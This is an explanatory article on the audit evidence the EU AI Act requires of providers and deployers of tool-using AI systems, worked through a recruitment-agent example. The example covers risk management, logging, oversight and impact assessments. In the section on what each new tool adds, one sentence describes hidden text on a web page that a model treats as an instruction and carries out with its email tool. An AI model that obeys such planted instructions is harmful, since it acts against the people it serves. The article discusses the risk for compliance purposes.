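# What audit evidence the EU AI Act requires for tool-using AI systems, and where technical standards fall short

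## What is a tool-using AI system, and who answers for it under the EU AI Act?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans a few practices, but most of its detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems, which are those in uses or products that the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring or medical devices. The companies that develop these systems must manage the risks and document how they did it, and the organisations that use them must operate and monitor them properly. An auditor or regulator must then determine from the records whether both did so.

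A tool-using AI system is one whose model can call other software (a search engine, an email server, a database, a payment service) and act on the results over several steps. Most people call such a system an AI agent, but the AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* treats them as ordinary AI systems, usually containing a general-purpose model, so the existing rules apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

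### A recruitment system and its four limits

Take an employer that buys a recruitment system from a software company. The system reads incoming applications, searches the applicant database, ranks the candidates, books interviews and drafts rejection emails. It has to stay within four limits:

- It reads only the files for the open vacancy.
- It sends no rejection without a recruiter's approval.
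- It never writes to payroll.
- It sends at most 200 emails a day.

The model at the centre of the system only takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software around it does the rest. Suppose a recruiter asks for a shortlist for a sales job. The software passes the request to the model, together with a description of each available tool and the details that the tool needs. The model returns a tool call, which is a short structured message that names one tool and fills in those details. In this case, the tool call might specify a database search for applicants to that vacancy. The search has not yet run when the model returns this message.

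The program reads the line, runs the search with the access rights the employer has given it, and adds the result to the text in front of the model. The model then produces its next message, which may be a call to open an applicant's CV, and the program executes that too. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer or the program stops it. One pass from the request to the last action is called a run and can contain dozens of calls.

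The model chooses each call based on the previous result instead of following a sequence written in advance, so two runs on the same request can take different routes. Inria (2026), a research institute, lists planning and memory alongside tool use as features of these systems, and memory may carry over from one conversation to later ones. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) identifies calling external tools as the critical difference from a language model on its own. It also notes that autonomy varies widely, from systems that wait for a person to confirm every action to systems that complete the whole chain alone. The recruitment system is between these two, since it needs approval only for rejections.

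### Why an auditor has to look at actions

When a system only produces a score or a text, an auditor can compare that output with what it should have been. This comparison is not enough for the recruitment system. The system could produce a sound shortlist but open 300 files from other vacancies while preparing it, and only a record of its calls would reveal the breach. The approval rule requires the recruiter to agree before an email is sent, and the limit of 200 emails applies to a total that may build up over many runs in a day. No single output can show whether the system followed either rule. Once a rejection has reached a candidate, the system also cannot unsend it by issuing a correction in its next message.

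An auditor can also inspect the loop at the point where every call passes through ordinary software, before it has any effect. That software can record the call or block it.

Nannini and colleagues reach the same conclusion through legal analysis. They find that the rules that apply to an agent depend on the field it works in, the kind of external actions it performs, and whose rights those actions affect. Its internal architecture matters much less, because most agents share the same tool-calling pattern. They therefore have the provider start with a complete list of what the agent can do in other systems, where its data goes, which systems it connects to and whom it affects.

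Outputs such as the ranking still matter. The system could rank women systematically lower while keeping to all four limits on every run, and an audit of the tool calls alone would not detect this.

### Who the provider is, and who the deployer is

The AI Act divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name (Article 3(3)). A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes (Article 3(4)). In the example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. One organisation can hold both roles, as an employer does when it builds a recruitment system for itself. A deployer can also become a provider later by changing a system or its purpose in certain ways.

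The software company probably did not train the model, so a third company is often involved. Nannini and colleagues describe the model and the recruitment system as two regulatory objects. The model falls under the Act's chapter on general-purpose AI, which places duties on the model's supplier, while the recruitment system falls under the chapter on high-risk systems. The software company answers for the whole recruitment system, including what the model does inside it. To help it do so, Article 25(4) requires the company and its suppliers of models, tools and services to agree in writing on the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not.

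Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a risk management system. The article is in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, and Article 16(a) makes the provider responsible for meeting that section's requirements. If an auditor finds that nobody analysed the risks of the recruitment system in advance, Article 9 supports a finding against the software company but not against the employer.

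The employer's own duties come mainly from Articles 26 and 27. Under Article 26, it must follow the instructions for use, in which the provider has to explain the system's purpose, limits, oversight and logs. It must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, monitor the system's operation, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must also tell candidates that it is using the system to help make decisions about them. Article 27 requires an assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights, but it applies chiefly to public bodies and private companies that provide public services, so it would usually not cover an ordinary private employer.

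The instructions for use connect the two sets of duties. If the software company writes in them that a recruiter must approve every rejection, an employer that switches off the approval step breaches Article 26. But if the employer alone set the ceiling of 200 emails, to protect its mail server, sending 250 emails in a day breaks the employer's own rule and probably not the AI Act. An auditor therefore has to know where each limit comes from before deciding whether breaking it also breaches the Act.

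### Why the recruitment system is high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is that it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment. The second is that its use appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas. Point 4 covers employment, and point 4(a) names systems intended for the recruitment or selection of people. According to *Recital 57*, these systems are included because they can perpetuate past discrimination in hiring against women, people with disabilities or applicants of a certain age or ethnic origin.

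One example in the European Commission's *Employment* is a tool that scores and ranks candidates for recruiters. The Commission counts it as high-risk even though the recruiters can review and override its recommendations, because the scores are a primary input to their decision. Article 6(3) exempts systems that only schedule interviews, organise the information in CVs or acknowledge applications, because each of these is a "narrow procedural task".

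The recruitment system in the example performs some of these exempt tasks, such as booking interviews, but it also ranks people. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) suggest that the booking function would probably not keep its exemption here. Where several components together influence a decision about an individual, the Commission would assess them as a single system, and the draft expressly includes agentic systems that work through linked actions. A procedural function keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed outputs that materially influence the individual case. It is hard to see how the booking function could be separated if one model decides both whom to rank highly and whom to invite.

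The system is still high-risk even though the recruiter approves rejections. In the same draft, the Commission treats intended purpose as the only test of whether a system falls under Annex III, and human involvement does not change that purpose. Human involvement can help a provider show that a task is merely procedural or preparatory. But the exemption for such tasks excludes any system that profiles people, and scoring applicants from their CVs very likely counts as profiling.

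The intended purpose is the use, context and conditions that the provider specifies for the system, in its sales material as well as its contracts. This matters when an employer buys a general office agent and uses it to handle job applications. If the provider presents the agent as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service does not help a provider whose demonstrations show the agent sorting CVs.

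The Commission published these guidelines in draft on 19 May 2026. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. This hardly matters for the ranking function, because Annex III itself is clear enough. The treatment of linked functions such as interview booking depends more on the Commission's interpretation.

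### From legal requirement to technical standard

The AI Act follows the pattern of EU product-safety law, which also governs toys, lifts and medical devices. Legislators set general requirements, for example that risks be acceptable or that logs make a system traceable, without specifying what level of risk is acceptable or which fields a log should have. The Commission then asks the European standardisation bodies (CEN and CENELEC for high-risk AI) to write standards that fill in the technical detail. These are called harmonised standards.

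Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that conforms to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority can rebut this "presumption of conformity" with evidence to the contrary. Providers can also demonstrate compliance by other means, but then they have to persuade the authority that their method is good enough.

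The standard also gives auditors something definite to check against. Without one, the software company and the auditor may have different but defensible ideas of adequate risk management, and no agreed text to settle the difference.

### The new dates

The lack of such standards is a large part of why the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Those rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had requested the standards in May 2023, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) that its research service updated in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed an April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, when the others were still in development.

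The European Union postponed the rules for high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation dates from 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The high-risk rules, including Articles 9, 26 and 27, now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Parliament and Council explained in the preamble that they postponed the rules mainly because standards and alternative guidance were late and member states were behind in setting up the national authorities that are to supervise the rules. They judged that keeping the original date would have raised the cost of compliance without justification.

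The recruitment system comes under Annex III, so neither the software company nor the employer has to meet the high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027. Other parts of the Act already apply. For example, the transparency rules of Article 50 are relevant now if the system chats with candidates.

Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply comes under them only if its design changes significantly after that date. The law firm Cooley (2026) explains that this exemption applies by type and model, so if the software company has lawfully sold one copy of its recruitment system before 2 December 2027, it can go on selling the same design without new obligations. How long a tool-using system would stay exempt is uncertain, because vendors often add tools and replace models, and any of those changes might count as significant. Providers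 and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed.

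## What does Article 9 require, and what records does it leave behind?

The software company's risk management system for its recruitment product is a set of policies, procedures and records, not a piece of software. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 9* requires the company, as the provider, to establish, implement, document and maintain this system as a "continuous iterative process" over the product's whole lifecycle. The company therefore has to apply its written policies and keep reviewing its risk assessment after launch.

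Article 9 requires the provider to look for risks that remain even if the product meets the requirements of neighbouring articles on data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider must reduce these risks to an acceptable level before putting the product on the market. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information (Article 9(3)). It largely excludes, for example, discrimination by a recruiter who would turn away older applicants with or without the software.

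### The steps and their records

Most of the evidence should be in the technical documentation. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 11* requires the provider to draw this up before sale, keep it up to date, and write it so that it demonstrates compliance. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents in nine points. Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, may supply them on a simplified form. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years after the product goes on the market, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *Technical documentation obligations for AI providers*.

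The Act seldom names the individual records, so the middle column below is partly an inference from what each duty presupposes.

| Duty in Article 9 | Record, and its place in Annex IV | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and analyse known and reasonably foreseeable risks in intended use (2)(a) | List of hazards, possible harms and affected people; point 3 | Whether the list covers every tool and external action, and incidents published about similar products |
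| Estimate and evaluate risks in intended use and foreseeable misuse (2)(b) | Probability and severity of each risk, with the basis for the estimate; misuse scenarios; point 5, and the instructions for use in point 1(h) | Whether the company can produce the data or reasoning behind an estimate |
| Evaluate further risks that monitoring after sale reveals (2)(c) | Complaints, incidents and their analysis; the monitoring plan in point 9 | Whether a given complaint led to a revised estimate or a recorded reason for leaving it alone |
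| Adopt measures, with design first (2)(d) and (5) | Measures linked to risks, with the reasons for choosing them; points 2(b), 2(e), 2(h) and 5 | Whether the measure exists in the version on sale, and whether a warning has replaced a feasible design change |
| Ensure that residual risk is acceptable, per hazard and overall (5) | Acceptance criteria and a signed, dated judgement; point 5 | Whether the criteria are older than the judgement, and whether the signatory had the authority to stop the sale |
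| Test against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand (6)–(8) | Test plan, logs, signed and dated reports; points 2(g) and 4 | Whether the thresholds are older than the results, and whether the tests used the version and tools on sale |
| Review and update regularly (2) | Version history and review notes; point 6 | Whether each new tool or model has a matching review |

The provider must also consider whether the product is likely to affect people under 18 or other vulnerable groups (Article 9(9)), which matters if an employer uses it to select apprentices. If other EU laws already require a company to manage risks internally, as they do for banks, the company may combine those procedures with the ones Article 9 requires.

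Annex IV is less demanding than the table may suggest. Point 5 requires "a detailed description of the risk management system", which a company could read as covering its procedure but not its individual estimates and judgements. That reading is hard to reconcile with Article 11, because a company cannot demonstrate that a residual risk is acceptable without showing what the risk is and why it accepted it. Similarly, test reports need a date and a signature, but no point in the annex expressly requires a date for the thresholds. A dated copy of its test plan would help a company prove that it set them before testing.

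According to Recital 65 in the Act's preamble, the provider should document and explain its choice of measures and, where relevant, involve experts and outside stakeholders. Recitals are not binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

### A rejection sent to the wrong candidate

Suppose two applicants for the sales job are both called Anna Novak. The recruiter rejects one and approves the draft email, but the model has put the other's address in the tool call. The second Anna Novak, who was on the shortlist, believes she has been rejected and accepts a job elsewhere, while the first hears nothing. If the email gives reasons, it also discloses the first applicant's data to the second. The product has still kept to its limit, because a recruiter approved the rejection.

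In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm. Here, the hazard is that the model chooses who receives an email that nobody can retract. The company records this hazard and its possible harms in its hazard list.

The company then estimates the risk, which the Act defines as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It replays old applications, with a recruiter reading each draft, and finds that 1 rejection in 500 goes to the wrong person. (All figures in this example are invented.) At that rate, an employer that sends 10,000 rejections a year would send 20 to the wrong person. The company rates the severity as high because an applicant can lose a job and never learn why. It also has to consider foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter approving fifty drafts with one click, and finds that the error rate is higher in that case.

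Article 9(5) sets the order in which the company must take measures. It must first eliminate or reduce the risk through design, as far as technically feasible. The company therefore stops the model from supplying addresses. Instead, the recruiter's decision includes an application number, and ordinary software uses that number to look up the address. The company then adds controls for the remaining risk. The approval screen shows the application number and vacancy beside each draft, accepts one approval at a time, and holds the email for thirty minutes so that the recruiter can cancel it. The company also tells employers in the instructions for use to merge duplicate records, and offers training. A warning to "check the address" would not have been enough by itself, because a better design was available.

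Measures can also interfere with each other, and Article 9(4) requires the provider to take this into account. A photograph on the approval screen would help the recruiter tell the two women apart, but it could also encourage discrimination based on appearance.

The company then tests the new version. Its metric is the share of rejections that reach someone other than the person the recruiter rejected. Before the test, the company set a probabilistic threshold, or limit on how often this may happen, of 1 in 4,000. It measures a rate of 1 in 5,000 on a test set with many duplicate names, though it takes a large number of test cases to support so low a figure. Article 9(8) requires testing before the product goes on the market but does not expressly require the company to repeat the tests afterwards, so an auditor who wants newer results has to rely on the general duty to review and update.

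The employer can still expect two wrong rejections a year, for example because a recruiter clicks on the wrong Novak. The company has to judge this residual risk acceptable, both on its own and as part of the product's overall risk, which includes bias in the ranking. A year later, an employer reports that two brothers who share an email address have read each other's rejections. The company had not considered this risk, so it has to revisit its estimate.

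If the company has kept its records properly, an auditor can start from the brothers' complaint and follow it back through the signed judgement, the test report and the measures to the original hazard. If any of these records is missing, the company cannot show how it reached its conclusion, although the product may still be safe.

### How much risk is acceptable?

The Act does not settle whether two wrong rejections a year are acceptable. Article 9(5) requires only that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", without specifying a level or who judges. The provider decides first, and an authority may later disagree. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, notes that there are also no numeric thresholds for harms such as bias or loss of privacy. The draft European standard requires providers to set objective criteria but specifies no acceptable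 levels, according to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*. The European Commission has announced guidelines on the obligations for high-risk systems, as Agence Europe reported in *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), but the Commission's May draft covered only classification.

Legal scholars disagree about which test fills the gap, and the choice can change the result. Suppose the company could build in approval by a second recruiter. This would cost the employer €10,000 a year, at two minutes per rejection and €30 an hour, and would prevent an average of 1.5 of the two remaining errors. If a wrong rejection does €5,000 worth of harm, the benefit is €7,500, which is less than the cost.

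The strictest test would require the second approval simply because it works. The Commission's 2021 proposal was closer to this test, since it required providers to reduce risks through design "as far as possible". The final text replaced this phrase with "as far as technically feasible", and several scholars conclude that the legislators gave up the strict test. I find the wording less conclusive, because technical feasibility does not obviously include cost.

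Teichmann reads "acceptable" as "as low as reasonably practicable", a test from safety engineering. Under this test, the provider has to keep reducing a risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than the benefit it brings. The second approval's €10,000 cost exceeds its €7,500 benefit, but not grossly, so the company would have to add it.

Other scholars use an ordinary cost–benefit test from the economics of accident law, under which the company could leave it out. They argue that a stricter rule would waste money and deter useful products, when the Act also aims to support innovation. The test is less exact than it looks because it depends on a prior value judgement, the €5,000 assigned to each error. Above roughly €6,700 per error the answer reverses, and there is no agreed price for a lost chance of a job, let alone for discrimination.

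A fourth approach compares the remaining risk with the benefits of the whole product, such as quicker answers for applicants. Some scholars consider this part of the normal meaning of "acceptable", provided that fundamental rights limit what the company may trade away. Ebers (2024), however, criticises the Act for lacking a risk-benefit analysis. EU medical device law supports his reading, since it expressly requires manufacturers to weigh risks against benefits and Article 9 has no similar requirement.

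A general reasonableness test would let providers consider whether a measure is worth its cost and whether it makes the product less useful, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the academic debate. The legislative history also makes it harder to read such a test into Article 9(5), because Parliament proposed adding reasonableness to the paragraph and the final version does not include it. Still, "acceptable" is broad enough that a court could adopt any of the last three approaches.

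Some outcomes would probably fail under all of them. Teichmann expects systematic discrimination to count as an unacceptable residual risk because it conflicts with the right to non-discrimination. He also argues that the standard tightens as technology improves. If competitors all start to verify recipients automatically, the company can no longer defend its two errors a year by citing a judgement it made before automatic checks became normal.

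Until a court or the Commission chooses a test, an auditor can check the company's reasoning more easily than its conclusion. The auditor can check whether the company set its criterion before it knew the results and applied the same one to similar risks. This catches a company that adjusts its criteria to fit its product, but not one that sets a lax criterion from the start and follows it. The auditor has to challenge a lax criterion on its merits, with little in the Act to cite. Recording the reasons with dates also protects the company, since after an accident people tend to overestimate how predictable it was.

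### Which risks must the provider foresee?

The provider has to look for "reasonably foreseeable" risks, but the Act does not define that phrase. The European Commission's *Article 3* does define reasonably foreseeable misuse, as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. *Recital 65* refers to "readily predictable human behaviour". This surely includes a busy recruiter approving fifty drafts without reading them.

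Teichmann asks what a reasonable provider should predict, given current knowledge of how people behave and where they will use the product. This resembles the test for negligence. Under this approach, claiming ignorance of a problem would not help a provider if a public database of AI incidents already listed it.

Scholars differ more on how long the company must keep searching for risks that nobody has yet seen. One view is that the more severe the possible harm, the harder the company must search. It would have to search hard for a fault that could send rejections to every applicant in the database, even if such a fault seems very unlikely. On the economic view, the company may stop once another round of testing costs more than its expected benefit. Severity still counts in that calculation, but a remote chance of finding something serious does not justify unlimited testing. An auditor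 who takes the first view can treat a thin search for catastrophic faults as a failing in itself, while one who takes the economic view needs some evidence that more searching would have been worthwhile.

Article 9(5)(a) requires the provider to reduce the risks identified and evaluated under the whole of paragraph 2, including those from misuse. Article 9(2)(d) is less clear, because it requires measures against the risks identified under point (a), which mentions only intended use. Read literally, it would let the company estimate the danger of bulk approval and then do nothing about it, but Article 9(5)(a) would make little sense if misuse needed no measures. Teichmann notes from the preamble that the company does not have to retrain its model for every case of misuse. Removing the button is enough to address bulk approval.

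### What each new tool adds

Tools make the list of foreseeable misuses longer because the result of one call can feed the next. There are 12 ways to use one tool and then a different one with four tools, and 90 with ten. Longer sequences add many more. Most combinations are harmless, but the provider has to find those that are not. Database search and email are each fairly safe alone, but together they can send an applicant's file to a stranger. If the company adds web search, a page may contain hidden text that the model treats as an instruction and carries out with the email tool. A calendar tool makes the Novak error worse because the model may also cancel the interview.

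Nannini and colleagues list applicant databases, calendars, email and internal HR databases among the systems recruitment agents typically connect to. A company can't test every sequence of calls across these systems, but it can group the tools by what they do (read data, change data, or send something that can't be recalled) and examine how data passes between the groups. This gives an auditor a list to work through, though it may miss a fault specific to one product.

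The company may not know which tools its customers will use, because many products let customers add more. An employer might connect payroll software so that the system can look up salary bands, and the system could then break its limit on payroll. Annex IV, point 1(b), requires the provider to describe how the product interacts, "or can be used to interact", with outside software. Those words seem to cover tools that a customer might add, but they can hardly require the provider to list every program on the market. Nannini and colleagues report that, as of early 2026, the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance on autonomous tool use clarifying where the duty ends.

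One solution is a closed list of tools that the software enforces. An auditor can then compare the list with the hazards and the test reports. If the company leaves the connector open, its own tests cover only the tools it had at the time, and any evidence about payroll has to come from the employer. The company also cannot rely on instructions that advise against connecting payroll. Some employers will predictably connect it if the connector makes that easy and useful, so the company needs a technical block or a recorded reason why none was feasible.

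## What must a deployer be able to show?

The employer that bought the recruitment system has to show how its recruiters used the system, who supervised it, and what the employer did when something went wrong. It does not have to hold the vendor's hazard list or test reports, and the vendor's documents cannot prove any of this. Sharma, in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, draws on readiness assessments of about a dozen organisations and reports that many had assumed they could. The sample is small and comes from one consultant's practice, but the mistake is easy to make because the Act's longest lists of documents concern providers.

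### An inventory of systems and tools

Sharma puts an inventory of AI systems first, although Article 26 does not mention one, because an employer can hardly show that it monitors a system it does not know it has. When he asks staff to name every AI system in use, they list three or four, and then someone from human resources mentions a screening tool that is being piloted.

The Agentic AI Foundation, which promotes open standards for agents, recommends recording every agent's purpose, owner, model, data access, tools and affected people, including for agents that teams installed without going through central purchasing. For the recruitment system, the entry should also state what each tool can do, such as read applicants' files or send email after approval, and the source of each limit.

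An auditor can compare this entry with the access rights the employer has granted. If the entry rules out payroll but the system's account can write to it, the auditor has found a weakness before any breach occurs.

The inventory is also a natural place to record why the employer considers a system high-risk or not. Sharma finds that most teams have an opinion on this but few have an approved written decision.

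### Article 26, duty by duty

The left column below summarises the duties in the European Commission's published text, and the right column is inference. The logs are the only record that Article 26 expressly requires an ordinary employer to keep.

| What Article 26 states | What the employer would hold (inferred) |
|---|---|
| Take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions (1) | The instructions in force, and dated settings showing that the approval step is on |
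| Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (2) | Names of recruiters and deputies, training records, and written authority to stop the system |
| Ensure that input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative (4) | Job criteria, a list of data sources, and notes of checks on them |
| Monitor operation on the basis of the instructions, and report risks and serious incidents (5) | Dated reviews, criteria for suspending use, and copies of notices |
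| Keep automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months (6) | Retention settings, and proof that someone can retrieve an old run |
| Inform workers' representatives and affected workers before use (7) | The dated notice and a list of recipients |
| Inform people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them (11) | The text on the application page and the date it went live |
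| Cooperate with authorities (12) | A named contact, and a file of requests and replies |

How well an auditor can check that the employer followed the instructions depends heavily on how precisely the software company wrote them. An auditor can check a setting if the instructions require a recruiter to approve every rejection, but has little to compare the setting with if they only recommend "appropriate human review". Article 26(3) also leaves the employer free to organise its own staff, so an auditor cannot insist on a second reviewer unless the instructions call for one.

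For oversight, Sharma looks for a named reviewer, the decisions that person may take, the events that should trigger intervention, and an escalation route. He warns that an organisational chart is not enough. In the Novak case, the recruiter would have to know how to cancel the email within thirty minutes and whom to tell. A certificate from a general AI course would not show that, though it may help with Article 4, on AI literacy. The European Union relaxed that article in July 2026, so companies must now support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. Article 26(2) is stricter because it requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary competence. A deployer needs separate evidence from operation to show that they use this competence when approving their fortieth draft of the day.

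The employer controls only some of the input data. It cannot decide what applicants write in their CVs, but it writes the job criteria and may upload profiles of successful employees for the system to compare applicants with. If nearly all of those employees are men, the employer has to ask whether the profiles are representative enough for the purpose.

Monitoring can lead to three responses. If a recruiter notices that the system undervalues part-time experience, the employer might report this to the software's provider, which needs such information for its own monitoring after sale. If women stop reaching the shortlist even though recruiters follow the instructions, the employer has reason to think that the system presents a risk. It must then suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces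 the Act. The employer must immediately report a serious incident, which can include a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, first to the provider and then to any importer or distributor and the authorities.

An auditor would compare the date the employer first knew of the problem with the dates of the suspension and the notices, so the employer needs a record of when somebody first raised the concern. Sharma reports that people often fall silent when he asks for the suspension threshold or the form for recording an incident.

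The logging duty covers only logs under the employer's control. If the software company hosts the system, it may hold most of the logs, so the employer needs a contractual right to obtain copies. Data protection law can also change the retention period. Requirements for what the logs contain apply to the provider's design.

The two duties to inform apply to different people. An outside candidate is not yet a worker, so the employer informs her under paragraph 11. If an employee applies for the same vacancy, paragraph 7 applies as well. Article 2(11), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows member states to keep laws that are more favourable to workers. If national law gives a works council a right to be consulted, a copy of the notice would not be enough evidence.

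A public employer must also confirm that the system is listed in the EU database of high-risk systems, and may not use it if it isn't.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess in advance how a high-risk system may affect people's fundamental rights. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The private employer in the example does not have to do this assessment, but a public hospital that uses the same product to hire nurses does.

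The amended text, which Eduverse reproduces, lists six elements. The hospital must describe:

- the hiring process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it intends to use it
- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to those groups, using the provider's information
- how it will implement human oversight
- what it will do if a risk materialises, including how people can complain

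The hospital must complete the assessment before first use and send the results to the market surveillance authority on a template from the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. In similar cases it can rely on an earlier assessment or one the provider carried out. It can also refer to its data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law requires for processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. If any of the six elements changes, the hospital must update the information.

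An auditor can compare several parts of the assessment with practice. If the hospital wrote that it would use the system twice a year and the logs show weekly use, the assessment is out of date. But Article 27, unlike Article 9 for providers, does not require the hospital to test the ranking or judge the remaining risk acceptable. Even a complete assessment is therefore weak evidence that the system does not discriminate, though it is good evidence that the hospital considered discrimination.

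A private employer may still need to carry out a data protection impact assessment, and Article 26(9) requires it to use the provider's information when it does. For many private employers, this will be the closest they come to doing their own risk assessment.

### Colorado's abandoned alternative

As originally passed, the US state of Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, would have required deployers themselves to have a risk-management programme, carry out impact assessments and take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* describes. An auditor could have asked an employer for its own analysis of a recruitment tool, even one built by another company.

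None of these duties ever applied. The legislature delayed the law's start date from February to June 2026. The AI company xAI then challenged the law in court in April, mainly on free-speech grounds, and the state's attorney general agreed to postpone enforcement, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the law.

The replacement drops both the risk-management programmes and the annual impact assessments (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, 2026). It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. The statute imposes duties of transparency and documentation, and gives consumers rights, where automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower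 Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

Colorado will require both developers and deployers to keep records, and its attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes that developers must keep their compliance records for three years. These records can show whether a company gave the required notices, but they need not include the deployer's own risk analysis, the main requirement the 2024 law would have added.

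### How an employer becomes a provider

In the EU, an employer can still become directly subject to Article 9 if it goes from being a deployer to being a provider. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* sets out three ways in which a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all of a provider's duties.

One way a deployer can become a provider is by putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. For example, an employer becomes the provider of a recruitment system if it offers the system to its subsidiaries under its own brand. A contract may allocate the obligations differently, and an auditor would need to see it.

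Another is to make a substantial modification to a system that remains high-risk. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the pre-sale check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) discusses the case of a retailer whose system ranks outside applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer starts using it to judge employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Schnurr considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not cover them. He finds smaller changes harder to classify, such as using the system for every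 vacancy, retraining it on the past year's applications, or lowering the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings page.

In each of these cases, the answer depends on what the provider assessed at the start. The fewer settings and tools the assessment covers, the more easily a customer can become a provider by accident. Suppose the employer connects payroll software to the recruitment system. If the recruitment system's provider assessed that connection, the employer probably remains a deployer. If the provider assessed only a closed list of tools that excludes payroll, the employer may have made a substantial modification, because the new tool creates a risk that nobody examined. The employer can judge this only if it knows which changes the assessment covers.

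The last way is to change the intended purpose of a system that was not classified as high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. This can happen without any programming. Suppose the employer licenses a general-purpose assistant for all its office staff. The human resources department writes a standing instruction to score every applicant for the sales job from one to ten, and connects the assistant to the applicant database and the email server. Schnurr analyses a similar tool, which sends CVs to a general-purpose system and returns a ranked shortlist, and concludes that the company that builds it becomes a provider. The employer does not have to sell the tool, because putting a system into service for its own use is enough.

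Article 9 then applies to the employer. It has to take the configured assistant through the same steps the software company followed in the Novak case, from the hazard list to the judgement on residual risk. It also needs a quality management system, technical documentation, a conformity assessment and a registration. It keeps its duties under Article 26 because it also uses the system. Just by writing instructions for the assistant, a department could therefore take on almost all the obligations that the software company has for a purpose-built product.

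The boundary is less clear if recruiters rank candidates themselves but ask the assistant to summarise CVs or compare applicants' skills. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers, which would conflict with the Act's aim of proportionate regulation. An auditor could look for signs of a settled purpose, such as shared scoring templates, a department policy or a permanent connection to the applicant database. An occasional question from one recruiter is much weaker evidence. Tool use makes the boundary harder to draw when an assistant with broad access starts sorting applicants while carrying out another request. Schnurr thinks the rule fits this case poorly because nobody deliberately chose the high-risk purpose.

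The vendor's marketing can also affect whether the employer remains a deployer. The European Commission's draft guidelines would count a broadly marketed assistant as high-risk from the start unless the vendor consistently excludes high-risk uses. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively a presumption against such vendors. If the assistant is high-risk from the start, the vendor is already the provider of a high-risk system, and the employer could argue that it remains a deployer. That argument is uncertain if the vendor never classified the assistant as high-risk, because Article 25(1)(c) refers to systems that have "not been classified as high-risk". The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

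If the vendor does consistently exclude recruitment, the employer is worse off. Normally, the original provider must help the new one by supplying technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The July 2026 amendments made these items explicit and added fines for failing to cooperate. But a vendor that has clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk owes none of this help. The employer would then have to comply with Article 9 without any right under that paragraph to the information it needs to do so.

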